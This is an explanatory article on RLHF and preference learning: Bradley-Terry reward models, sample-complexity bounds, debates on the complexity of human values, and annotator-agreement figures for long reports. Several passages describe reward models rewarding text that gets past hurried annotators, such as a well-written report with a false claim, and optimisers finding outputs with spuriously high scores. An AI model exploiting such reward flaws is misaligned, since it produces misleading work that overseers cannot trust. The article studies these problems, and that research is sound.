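# Are human preferences over long, open-ended outputs simple enough to learn reliably?

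## How are human preferences turned into a training signal?

Preference learning methods train an AI system on people's choices between alternatives. They are best known for their use in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

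Preference learning uses people's choices between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good story, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect a limited number of these choices, train a model to predict them, and then train the language model to write what the predictor scores highly. The most common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes that people's preferences are regular enough for a model to learn from as many choices as a developer can afford to collect. This assumption has worked well for short answers, but it is much less clear that it holds for long-form outputs, meaning texts of roughly a thousand words or more with no single correct answer, such as research reports, stories and legal analyses.

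### From a choice to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring on his first real date, a bicycle ride to the beach. One summary describes him as terrified and leaves out the cycling, while another mentions the cycling and describes him as a bit nervous and excited. For each comparison, an annotator, a person who compares or scores outputs, reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. The two outputs and the label marking the better one make up a preference pair. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of these comparisons.

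Ouyang and colleagues applied the same recipe to a much wider range of requests, such as one for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Their team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which gathers pairs efficiently because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 of them. Other developers ask how strong a preference is, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but usually keep only the winner and the loser for training. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer is only the better of those on offer, and every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

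The pairs then serve to train a reward model, a model that scores outputs or chooses between them. The usual way to build one is to take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a small layer that returns a single number. This model reads the request together with an output, and the number is the output's score. Annotators never supply such numbers, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring output A to output B depend only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

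$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%. A difference of two points gives 88%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_w$ the score of the winner and $r_l$ the score of the loser, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

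$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

In the earlier pair, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together, with an adjustment nearly three times as large. Over many comparisons, these adjustments balance when the predicted chance of choosing A matches the share of annotators who chose it, so the scores settle at a difference of 1 if 73% choose A. The difference is the same whether 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B.

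Because Bradley-Terry places every output on one scale, it also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C under the model, even if people usually prefer C to A.

With the reward model in place, the language model starts to practise. It writes an output for a request, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that score higher. The full reward that Stiennon and colleagues used has a second term:

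$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the output's probability under the current language model with its probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift. The penalty keeps the language model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes nearly the same procedure and specifies that the score comes only once, at the end of the output, so a three-thousand-word report gets a single number, just as a two-line summary does.

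The method worked well enough to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the outputs of their largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. One popular alternative among the many variants developed since, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows that it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

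### Numbers and written verdicts

The reward model described so far is a classifier reward model, which takes an output and returns one number with no written reasoning. Developers now also use LLM judges, language models that compare or score outputs in words. Researchers often call the two types "discriminative" and "generative" reward models, as does *RRC* (2026).

An LLM judge may need no special training. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for having a language model judge two answers impartially. The model must consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore their order and length. It writes a short explanation before choosing the first answer, the second, or a tie. Other LLM judges are trained further on preference pairs so that their written verdicts match people's choices more often.

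According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), classifier reward models take little compute to run and are often strong on the kind of text they trained on, but they don't explain why one response beat another. An off-the-shelf LLM judge does give reasons, but without a structured procedure it is prone to rewarding an answer's style. The reasons it writes may also not be what determined its verdict.

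Developers now also have language models label some of the pairs, which costs far less than hiring people. Lambert notes that nobody outside the labs knows the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models. An LLM judge still needs knowledge of human preferences, which it gets partly from its general training, because its labels are a poor substitute for human ones if people would disagree with them.

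### How much do two annotators agree?

If two competent annotators often pick different winners, a reward model can't match both. The simplest measure of this disagreement is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

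Those figures flatter the annotators, because two people who toss a coin over every pair will agree on half of them. Chance-corrected agreement takes the coin tosses out. The usual statistic for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that guessing would produce. On a two-way choice where each option wins about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5. Raw agreement of 70% then gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. One way to picture this is to imagine 100 pairs. In 40 of them the better output is obvious to both annotators, and over the other 60 they toss coins. They agree on all of the 40 and on about 30 of the 60, which makes 70. By the same arithmetic, the 72.6% for InstructGPT comes to about 0.45.

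The correction depends on how often annotators would agree by guessing, so the same raw agreement can give different kappas. If annotators can also call a tie, and use all three options equally often, guessing produces agreement only a third of the time, and 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. Studies with more than two annotators per item often report Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can be calculated when some labels are missing. For both statistics, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

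Raw agreement is also a different quantity from the Bradley-Terry probability, though both are often near 73%. If two annotators each independently have a 73% chance of choosing A, they both choose A 53.3% of the time and both choose B 7.3% of the time, so they agree on about 61% of such pairs.

### The premise in its original form

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the premise as two assumptions, the first of which is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues argued that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well at fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples. They noted that with unlimited data a reward model could memorise the right score for everything, so the practical question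 is whether it gets accurate enough on the amount of feedback that people can provide within a realistic budget.

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, people can train a system to do things they couldn't do themselves. Leike and colleagues noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where an answer is as hard to check as to produce, unless the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. They also set aside the question of whose preferences should count, and warned that the approach was not guaranteed to succeed.

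Jan Leike's December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* made a longer case for the second assumption. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers judge work in far less time than it takes to do. Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, because a research paper is a long text with no answer key. Writing a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time. Leike called that rate incredibly high, but NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would already agree 62.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.39, close to the value for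 70% agreement on an even two-way choice. This suggests that twelve hours of expert review provides real signal but also a good deal of noise.

The same essay has counterexamples. Checking whether nutritional supplements contain what's on the label takes laboratory equipment, so buyers can't tell, and poor products flood the market. Text written to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate than text written in good faith. Leike returned to the subject in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, and reported that Anthropic's researchers had worked on "hard fuzzy tasks" for a good part of 2025 without making much progress.

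Both assumptions rest on a third, that any preference can be quantified and measured. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) find this idea in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and trace the method back to it. Reinforcement learning took its notion of reward from fields such as control engineering, where a goal like using the least energy has a definite best solution, but a taste in essays may not have one.

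### Why length puts the premise under strain

The most obvious difficulty with longer outputs is the time needed to compare them. Labelling the Reddit summaries took thousands of hours, even though each was at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). If each comparison instead involved two reports of 3,000 words, an annotator reading 240 words a minute would need 25 minutes to read both. A dataset of the same size would then take some 27,000 hours of reading, not counting any fact-checking. The source material can take even longer to read than the output. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked on summaries of whole novels, which an annotator can't properly judge without having read the novel. They estimated that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times more per data point than their own method, in which annotators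 judged summaries of short sections and then summaries of those summaries. Leike and colleagues had foreseen the problem with a hypothetical system that writes fantasy novels, where the user has to read the entire book to give one piece of feedback.

This is consistent with the second assumption, that outputs are easier to evaluate than to produce. A novel might take a year to write and two days to read. But the number of labels people can provide depends on how much time and effort each evaluation takes. Evaluating can be a hundred times easier than writing and still be too slow to yield the number of comparisons that the first assumption requires.

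Annotators also have more qualities to judge when outputs are long. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A research report can have all of these and still fail because its argument doesn't follow, its sources are weak, or it states guesses as findings. When one report is better argued and the other is more accurate, the annotator has to decide how much each quality counts, but the label records only which report they preferred. A two-way label carries at most one bit of information however long the texts are, so as outputs get longer, each comparison gives the reward model less information about each quality it has to learn.

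Errors are also harder to detect in long outputs. Anyone who doubts a summary of a news article can read the article. Checking a claim on page nine of a legal analysis may require reading the case it cites, and only a reader who remembers both the second and twentieth chapters of a story can notice a contradiction between them. Wu and colleagues mention the option of scoring something easier, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, but warn that such substitutes usually match the real goal less well. Annotators short of time may unintentionally make a similar substitution by judging the prose and trusting the facts. If the better-written report is the one with a false claim, they label it the winner, and the reward model learns from that label as it would from a correct one.

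## What would it mean for preferences to be simple enough to learn?

People who call human preferences simple can mean at least four different things:

- A single score exists, so that every output has a number and people prefer the output with the higher number.
- The score is compact, which means that a small number of learnable quantities can predict it, such as how much readers care about accuracy and how much about clarity.
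- A reward model can learn the score from as many comparisons as a developer can afford.
- The learned score stays right on outputs unlike those in the training data.

Some of these conditions can hold without the others. If someone ranked every possible novel in a consistent order that followed no pattern, a score would exist, but nobody could learn it without asking about each novel. A score learned from news summaries could be compact and take little data to learn, yet still be wrong on legal analyses. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* similarly sorts the ways reward models fail into misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and rewards that generalise wrongly. More comparisons don't fix all of these problems, because they can't produce a score if people's choices don't follow one.

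### When does a single score exist?

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts from a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954. By this theorem, a score can represent preferences if they are complete, transitive and continuous. Completeness means that for any two outputs, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, which Bradley-Terry can't represent. Continuity means, roughly, that a tiny change in an output never changes a preference abruptly. Continuity matters little here, because there are finitely many texts up to a given length, and the other two conditions are enough for a finite set.

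Completeness is also doubtful for long texts, though cycles get most of the attention. A reader may have no view on whether a thorough, dull history of the Suez crisis is better than a vivid, patchy one. If the reader considered the two equally good, adding one useful footnote to the dull history would make them prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. Preference pairs hide this when annotators have to pick a winner.

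Real annotators also choose differently on different days. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to model this, in which a person adds a random amount to each output's score and picks the output with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Bradley-Terry therefore assumes a consistent score plus one particular kind of noise, but it doesn't limit how complicated the score can be.

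### How many comparisons does it take?

To say anything about learning, one has to assume something about how the score depends on the text. The simplest assumption is that it is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

$$r = \theta_1 \phi_1 + \theta_2 \phi_2 + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ measures something about the output, such as how clear it is, and each weight $\theta_i$ says how much that counts. The features are known in advance and the weights are not. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed what happens when someone fits the weights to $n$ comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

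$$\text{error} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The error is the typical gap, measured as a root mean square, between the learned and true differences in score over the pairs that annotators compared. It scales roughly as the square root of $d/n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes twice as many. Zhu and colleagues point out that no method can improve on this rate in general. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $d$ or $n$, but it grows quickly with the range of possible scores, because when annotators always pick A over B, we can infer that A's score is much higher but learn very little about how much higher.

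The bound does not depend on the number of possible texts, even though that number is enormous. Every comparison gives information about the same $d$ weights, and those weights apply to every possible report. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues. A 3,000-word report is about 4,000 tokens, so the number of possible token sequences of that length has more than 20,000 digits, and doubling the length squares that number. Zhu and colleagues even allow for infinitely many outputs.

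The catch is that nobody hands the developer the right ten features. Yao and colleagues studied the case where the score depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features and the learner doesn't know which. Their example is a phone buyer who cares about price, camera and interface and ignores thousands of other attributes. The best achievable squared error then falls from the order of $d/n$ to the order of

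$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

Trying every possible set of $k$ features would take far too long. A standard shortcut is to penalise the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This gets close to the same rate under some extra conditions on the data.

We can roughly estimate how much depends on compactness. We assume a target error of 0.1, small enough that a true 73% chance of preferring A might be estimated as 75%. We also set all the constants to 1, ignore the $\log(1/\delta)$ term, and allow 25 minutes to read each pair of 3,000-word reports.

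| What the score depends on | Comparisons | Hours of reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 known features | 1,000 | 420 |
| 10 features out of 4,096, the learner doesn't know which | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| All 4,096 features | 410,000 | 170,000 |

The real constants could be much larger than 1, so only the rough proportions are meaningful. Even so, the top row would take one person a few months, while the bottom row would take about 95 people a year of full-time reading. A large number of qualities that each matter would therefore be a good reason to doubt that preferences over reports can be learned, but the huge number of possible reports is not. Whether people's preferences are in fact compact has to be measured.

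None of this covers outputs unlike the training data, because the bound averages the error over the pairs that annotators saw. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an example with only four possible outputs, a system that always picks the output with the highest learned score falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learned from. If an output rarely appears in the comparisons, its score is mostly a guess, and a system that looks for high scores will find outputs whose scores are too high by chance. Their remedy is to lower the scores of outputs that the data covers poorly. Leike and colleagues had set this problem aside in 2018, calling poor performance outside the training data relevant to their assumption that intentions are learnable but "not contradictory" to it. The two are logically consistent, but a developer who trains a model against the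 score needs it to be accurate on outputs that no annotator has compared.

### A report in twenty sections

A weighted sum seems like a poor description of a long report, because the parts have to fit together. If a report has 20 sections and a reader scores each one separately, the sum needs 20 weights, or fewer if the same standards apply throughout. By the arithmetic above, learning 20 weights takes about 2,000 comparisons.

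But a report can be bad even when each of its sections is good. Section 3 might describe a shrinking market while the forecast in section 17 assumes growth. Any of the 190 pairs of sections could conflict like this. There are also 1,140 triples, and some conflicts appear only when three sections are read together. For example, section 4 might set a budget of £10 million, of which section 9 spends £6 million and section 15 spends £7 million. Together they exceed the budget, although no two of these sections conflict on their own. If the reward model needed a separate weight for every section, pair and triple, it would have 1,350 weights to learn and would need 135,000 comparisons. Including larger groups, over a million combinations of sections could conflict.

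Nobody has preferences like that, though. A reader who dislikes contradictions has one criterion, "no contradictions", rather than 1,330 separate opinions about which sections may contradict which. That criterion adds one weight to the other 20, so the number of comparisons needed barely increases.

The hard part is now finding out whether the report meets the criterion. Someone still has to check the 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of sections, and a report of 40 sections has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. The example separates weighting, which is how much each quality counts in the overall judgement, from detection, which is telling whether a given text has the quality. The term "complicated preferences" usually covers both. The bound from Zhu and colleagues is only about weighting. It assumes the features are given and correct, but for "no contradictions", most of the work is in detecting the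 feature.

The two difficulties also call for different data. To learn how much readers mind a contradiction, somebody has to ask them. Whether section 3 contradicts section 17 depends mostly on the report itself, so a developer can plant contradictions in good reports and train a checker on them without preference labels.

If annotators are poor at detecting flaws, their labels also give the wrong weights. Suppose a contradiction lowers a report's score by 2 points for anyone who notices it, but only a quarter of annotators do. When two reports are otherwise equally good, annotators who spot the contradiction choose the consistent report 88% of the time and the rest choose at random, so the consistent report wins about 60% of the time overall. A reward model trained on these labels learns a penalty of about 0.4 points. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this estimate, because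 the labels alone can't distinguish annotators who miss contradictions from annotators who hardly mind them.

Some interactions between parts can't be reduced to one criterion. A joke in the introduction may be welcome in a light report but grating in one about a hospital's death rate, and extra detail may help until readers lose track of the argument. In such cases, how much one quality matters depends on another, and a learner that detected every quality perfectly would still have to learn that dependence. The example shows that length alone doesn't make weighting complicated, but preferences over long texts might still have more of these dependencies than preferences over short ones.

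### Simple relative to what?

The number of features depends on how outputs are described as well as on the preferences themselves. Zhu and colleagues include a special case in which every output has its own feature, shared with no other output. Then $d$ is the number of possible outputs, which is the 20,000-digit number mentioned earlier. The same preferences could therefore be learnable when outputs are described by shared features but hopeless to learn when they are described this way.

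For language models, the features are usually a few thousand numbers that the pretrained model computes about the text, and the reward model's added layer puts weights on them. If pretraining has already produced a number that tracks "this argument is circular", a reward model can learn to care about circular arguments from a handful of comparisons. If it hasn't, the weights have nothing to attach to. (Developers normally let the rest of the model change during reward training as well, so the bound describes a simpler procedure than the one they use.)

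In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), Gunnar Zarncke argued that human values are learnable only if a few dimensions drive them. Using a known formula for learning from expert demonstrations, he estimated that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that reducing the dimensions to 10 would cut that number by a factor of about 200. One commenter on the post supported a low number of dimensions by pointing out that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity can often control whether it behaves well or badly across very different tasks. Another replied that models probably also have a single direction for "elephant", but that nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains a lot of information about elephants.

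The reply is right, and this helps developers. Defining good writing from scratch would mean specifying all of that stored knowledge, but a developer with a pretrained model only has to point to it. The stored knowledge is also limited in size. Another comment in the thread observed that an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes and has a decent notion of goodness somewhere inside, along with everything else it has learned.

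A model's existing features can capture preference poorly. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. On a model with 2.6 billion parameters, a linear probe, which can only weight and add features, was right on about 61% of new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A nonlinear probe was right on about 65%. An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5% and 95.2%, but Kirin got the lower figures after remeasuring with the same model and data. Stronger models may well do better than this one small model, but the result is a reason not to assume that pretraining makes preference easy to read from a model's internal states.

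Developers can also choose the features more deliberately. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects people's feedback in ordinary language, uses language models to condense their reasons into a few named dimensions, and then uses a linear map to locate each dimension in a model's representation of the text. Preference learning then only involves weighting those dimensions, which is simpler but leaves out whatever people didn't mention.

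### The dispute over human values

People were arguing about whether human values in general are simple before anyone trained a reward model on research reports. Beren Millidge took the optimistic side in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an openly speculative post. He proposed that values are mostly concepts carried by language, which people learn from the world around them much as they learn other concepts. If this is right, a language model trained on what people write learns human values from much the same material as people do.

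A broader argument starts from the same idea. People discuss their values constantly, so ordinary text has plenty of data on them, and a model that learns to predict the text comes to understand values with little extra training. Reward models are consistent with this, since adding a single layer to a language model often works well with little effort. Child development is too, since small children know very well what they want long before they can get it. Judging is also generally easier than doing, as Leike also argued.

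This argument makes a decent case that preferences are compact, given a pretrained model, and practical to learn, but it assumes that a score exists. Its main weakness for long-form outputs is that it addresses how to weight the qualities of a text, not how to tell whether a text has them. Book reviews, marking guides and referee reports are full of statements about what makes a text good, so a language model has surely learned that a legal analysis should cite cases that support its claims. But it can't learn from people's talk about values whether a particular case supports a particular claim. The example of children doesn't help here either, because a three-year-old can reliably judge whether they want ice cream but can't judge a legal analysis.

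Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In *Complexity of value*, he measures complexity by the amount of information needed to specify what people want to an AI that can't observe humans any further. He quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, truth, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation, and argues that the items don't reduce to one another or to any short formula. He adds that value is fragile, meaning that a specification with 95% of the right content might deliver none of the value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom and so replays one perfect experience forever.

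Much of this is compatible with learning from comparisons. The definition rules out further looking at humans, which is what collecting preference pairs does. Yudkowsky has since added a note to his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that it concerns the complexity of what an AI would have to want and did not claim that an AI would struggle to understand or predict human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett concluded that the complexity argument shows only that AI has to learn values because nobody can write them down. He thought GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. A common answer to Barnett is that judging everyday dilemmas as well as a person is much easier than specifying a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can.

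Preferences over long texts can also be fragile. A report can be clear, thorough and well argued and still be worthless because its sources are made up. A simple score can capture this by weighting real sources so heavily that every such report ranks at the bottom. But a single wrong weight, or a single failure to detect made-up sources, can do far more harm than you would expect from the average error.

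Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to outputs unlike the training data. He contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core. The abilities humans evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes later turned out to work for general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that learns to do the right thing on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on D. Likewise, a reward model trained on summaries and chat replies may not have learned what matters in a novel. The risk depends on how much the kinds of writing have in common. Accuracy and clarity matter in most of them, but a contradiction that ruins a report may be essential to a story with an unreliable narrator.

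Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human preferences, considers it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do in every possible situation. People make mistakes, so inferring what they want from their choices requires a model of their mistakes, and the choices alone don't show which ones were mistaken. The usual test of a model, how accurately it predicts behaviour, doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate prediction reproduces the mistakes too.

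Christiano grants that simple assumptions about error are good enough in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally. The Bradley-Terry model makes such an assumption by treating a choice of the lower-scoring output as random error. That seems reasonable for two-line summaries of a Reddit post, but much less so when hurried annotators choose the better-written report with the false claim, because they will repeat the mistake and their colleagues will make it too. A compact score that measures what gets past annotators could predict those choices almost perfectly, from few comparisons and on new kinds of report.

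An annotator who prefers a response containing a false claim may have missed the claim or may care more about the prose. One can try to find out which by pointing out the false claim and asking the annotator to choose again. An annotator who switches had missed it, and one who doesn't may care more about the prose. But the test only works if somebody has found the false claim, and it requires deciding that the better-informed choice is the one that counts.

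## How often do people agree, and does agreement fall as outputs grow longer?

Two people who compare the same two outputs typically pick the same winner about 70% of the time. The rate is similar for two-line summaries and for research reports of several thousand words. But the studies differ in so many other ways that we can't isolate the effect of length on agreement.

Most of what we know comes from short outputs, such as the Reddit summaries and the InstructGPT data, where agreement was about 73%. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, write that earlier work commonly reports 60% to 75%, citing Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless chat data among others. Later tests for reward models and LLM judges also use short outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured seven of these tests and found average output lengths of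 94 to 446 tokens.

### Agreement on reports and other specialised texts

Deep research systems are language models that search the web and write long reports with citations. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences over such reports in Chinese and English. Three experts, from a pool of 16 with at least a master's degree, independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.428, close to the 0.45 for InstructGPT. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

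Agreement depended on the report's subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. On a two-way choice, the highest and lowest values correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 67%. That gap of about eight points is larger than the gap between Reddit summaries and reports, which is less than two points.

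Lv and colleagues made agreement harder by removing reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, then keeping only the two best of the remaining reports for each question. They made it easier by requiring experts to match at least 80% of the reference labels on 20 practice pairs before starting, and by reviewing any batch of labels with a kappa below 0.4. Experts were also instructed that when one report was better in some respects and worse in others, they should put answering the question first, then usefulness, then completeness, then coherence. Because the instructions supplied part of the weighting, these experts had less to disagree about than readers with only their own priorities to go on.

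It's also unclear how thoroughly the experts read. They were told to read both reports in full, compare them side by side, and spend 10 to 15 minutes per pair on average. At 240 words a minute, reading two 1,800-word reports once takes the full 15 minutes, which leaves no time to compare them. Reports from deep research systems are often several times longer than that. If these were too, the 71.4% partly measures agreement between experts who skimmed.

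*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) found much lower agreement. Five experts ranked reports on computer science questions, three at a time, and two experts gave the same label on only 55.0% of the resulting pairs. The paper also gathered annotator agreement rates from other benchmarks: 68% on OpenScholar, 68.4% on DeepResearch Bench and 84% on ResearchQA. DeepResearchGym is an outlier with a kappa of 0.87, which would be about 93.5% raw agreement on an even two-way choice.

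Agreement on legal texts shows a similar spread. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared AI-written work such as client emails and deal checklists, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.2% agreement across a range of Chinese legal tasks. In an older study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), experts compared answers to questions asked on Reddit.

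The table puts these figures together, roughly from short outputs to long ones. A dash means that the figure comes without that detail.

| Task and source | Output length | Annotators | Ties | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | up to 48 tokens | researchers | – | 73% |
| General requests (Ouyang and colleagues) | – | about 40 contractors | – | 72.6% |
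| Economics, physics and biology questions (Xu and colleagues) | shorter than for history | 2 or 3 experts per field | not allowed | kappa 0.40, 0.50 and 0.52 |
| History questions (Xu and colleagues) | human answers average 356 words | 3 experts | not allowed | kappa 0.65 |
| Chinese legal tasks (Huang and colleagues) | a few hundred words | – | allowed | 79.2%, or 83.9% without ties |
| Questions on university subjects, in Chinese (Jin and colleagues) | about 980 tokens on average | 3 PhD students | allowed | 77–80% |
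| Legal work (Yang and colleagues) | – | 51 lawyers | not allowed | 66.2% match with the majority |
| Computer science reports (Hwang and colleagues) | full reports | 5 experts, 2 per pair | allowed | 55.0% |
| Research reports on many subjects (Lv and colleagues) | full reports | 16 experts, 3 per pair | not allowed | 71.4%, kappa 0.428 |
| OpenScholar, from Hwang and colleagues | full reports | experts | – | 68% |
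| ResearchQA, from Hwang and colleagues | full reports | experts | – | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym, from Hwang and colleagues | full reports | experts | – | kappa 0.87 |
| DeepResearch Bench, from Hwang and colleagues | median about 9,600 tokens | experts | – | 68.4% |

The length for DeepResearch Bench comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured the 200 Chinese reports that have public human scores. A typical report is 200 times as long as the longest Reddit summary, yet raw agreement is less than five points lower. The rows aren't comparable, so we can't conclude that length hardly matters. The treatment of ties, the difference in quality between the outputs and the selection of pairs can each change agreement by ten points or more, which is enough to hide a large effect of length or create the appearance of one.

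The rows don't all measure the same thing. Matching a majority is easier than matching one other person, because the majority's choice is less noisy. Suppose 66.2% of lawyers favour one side in each comparison. A lawyer would then match the majority of a large group 66.2% of the time, but a single colleague only about 55% of the time. The true figure for two lawyers would be higher if some comparisons were much clearer than others. It would probably also be higher if they had read the same texts, since Yang and colleagues generally gave different lawyers different versions of each document.

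### What counts as agreement when someone calls a tie?

In the study by Hwang and colleagues, expert annotators gave gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports and could award the same medal twice. The main agreement rate is 55.0%, with cases where one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner counted as disagreements. A more lenient rule for ties raises agreement on the same labels to 82.9%. Changing the tie rule in this one dataset therefore moves agreement across almost the whole range seen between report benchmarks.

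For example, suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 50 and opposite winners in 20, and in the other 30 one calls a tie while the other picks a winner. Agreement is 50% if the 30 mixed cases count as disagreements, 65% if they get half credit, 71% if they are left out, and 80% if they get full credit. All four are reasonable summaries of the same judgements, but readers can't work out the others from a paper that reports only one.

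Forbidding ties removes this choice but can lower agreement. Two annotators who see no difference between two reports would agree if they could both call a tie, but they agree only half the time if they have to pick a winner. Lv and colleagues forbade ties anyway, because in their pilot studies ties were concentrated in borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data.

Kappa doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also depends on how often annotators call ties. Agreement of 55.0% gives a kappa of only 0.10 if they almost never call ties, but about 0.33 if they use all three options equally often. The 55.0% from Hwang and colleagues and the 71.4% from Lv and colleagues are therefore closer than they look, by an amount that depends on how often the medals were tied.

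### How different are the two outputs?

People agree more when one output is clearly better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators with identical tastes agree on 50% of pairs when the outputs have equal scores, 61% when the scores differ by one point, 79% when they differ by two and 91% when they differ by three. A study can therefore raise its agreement just by comparing outputs whose scores are further apart.

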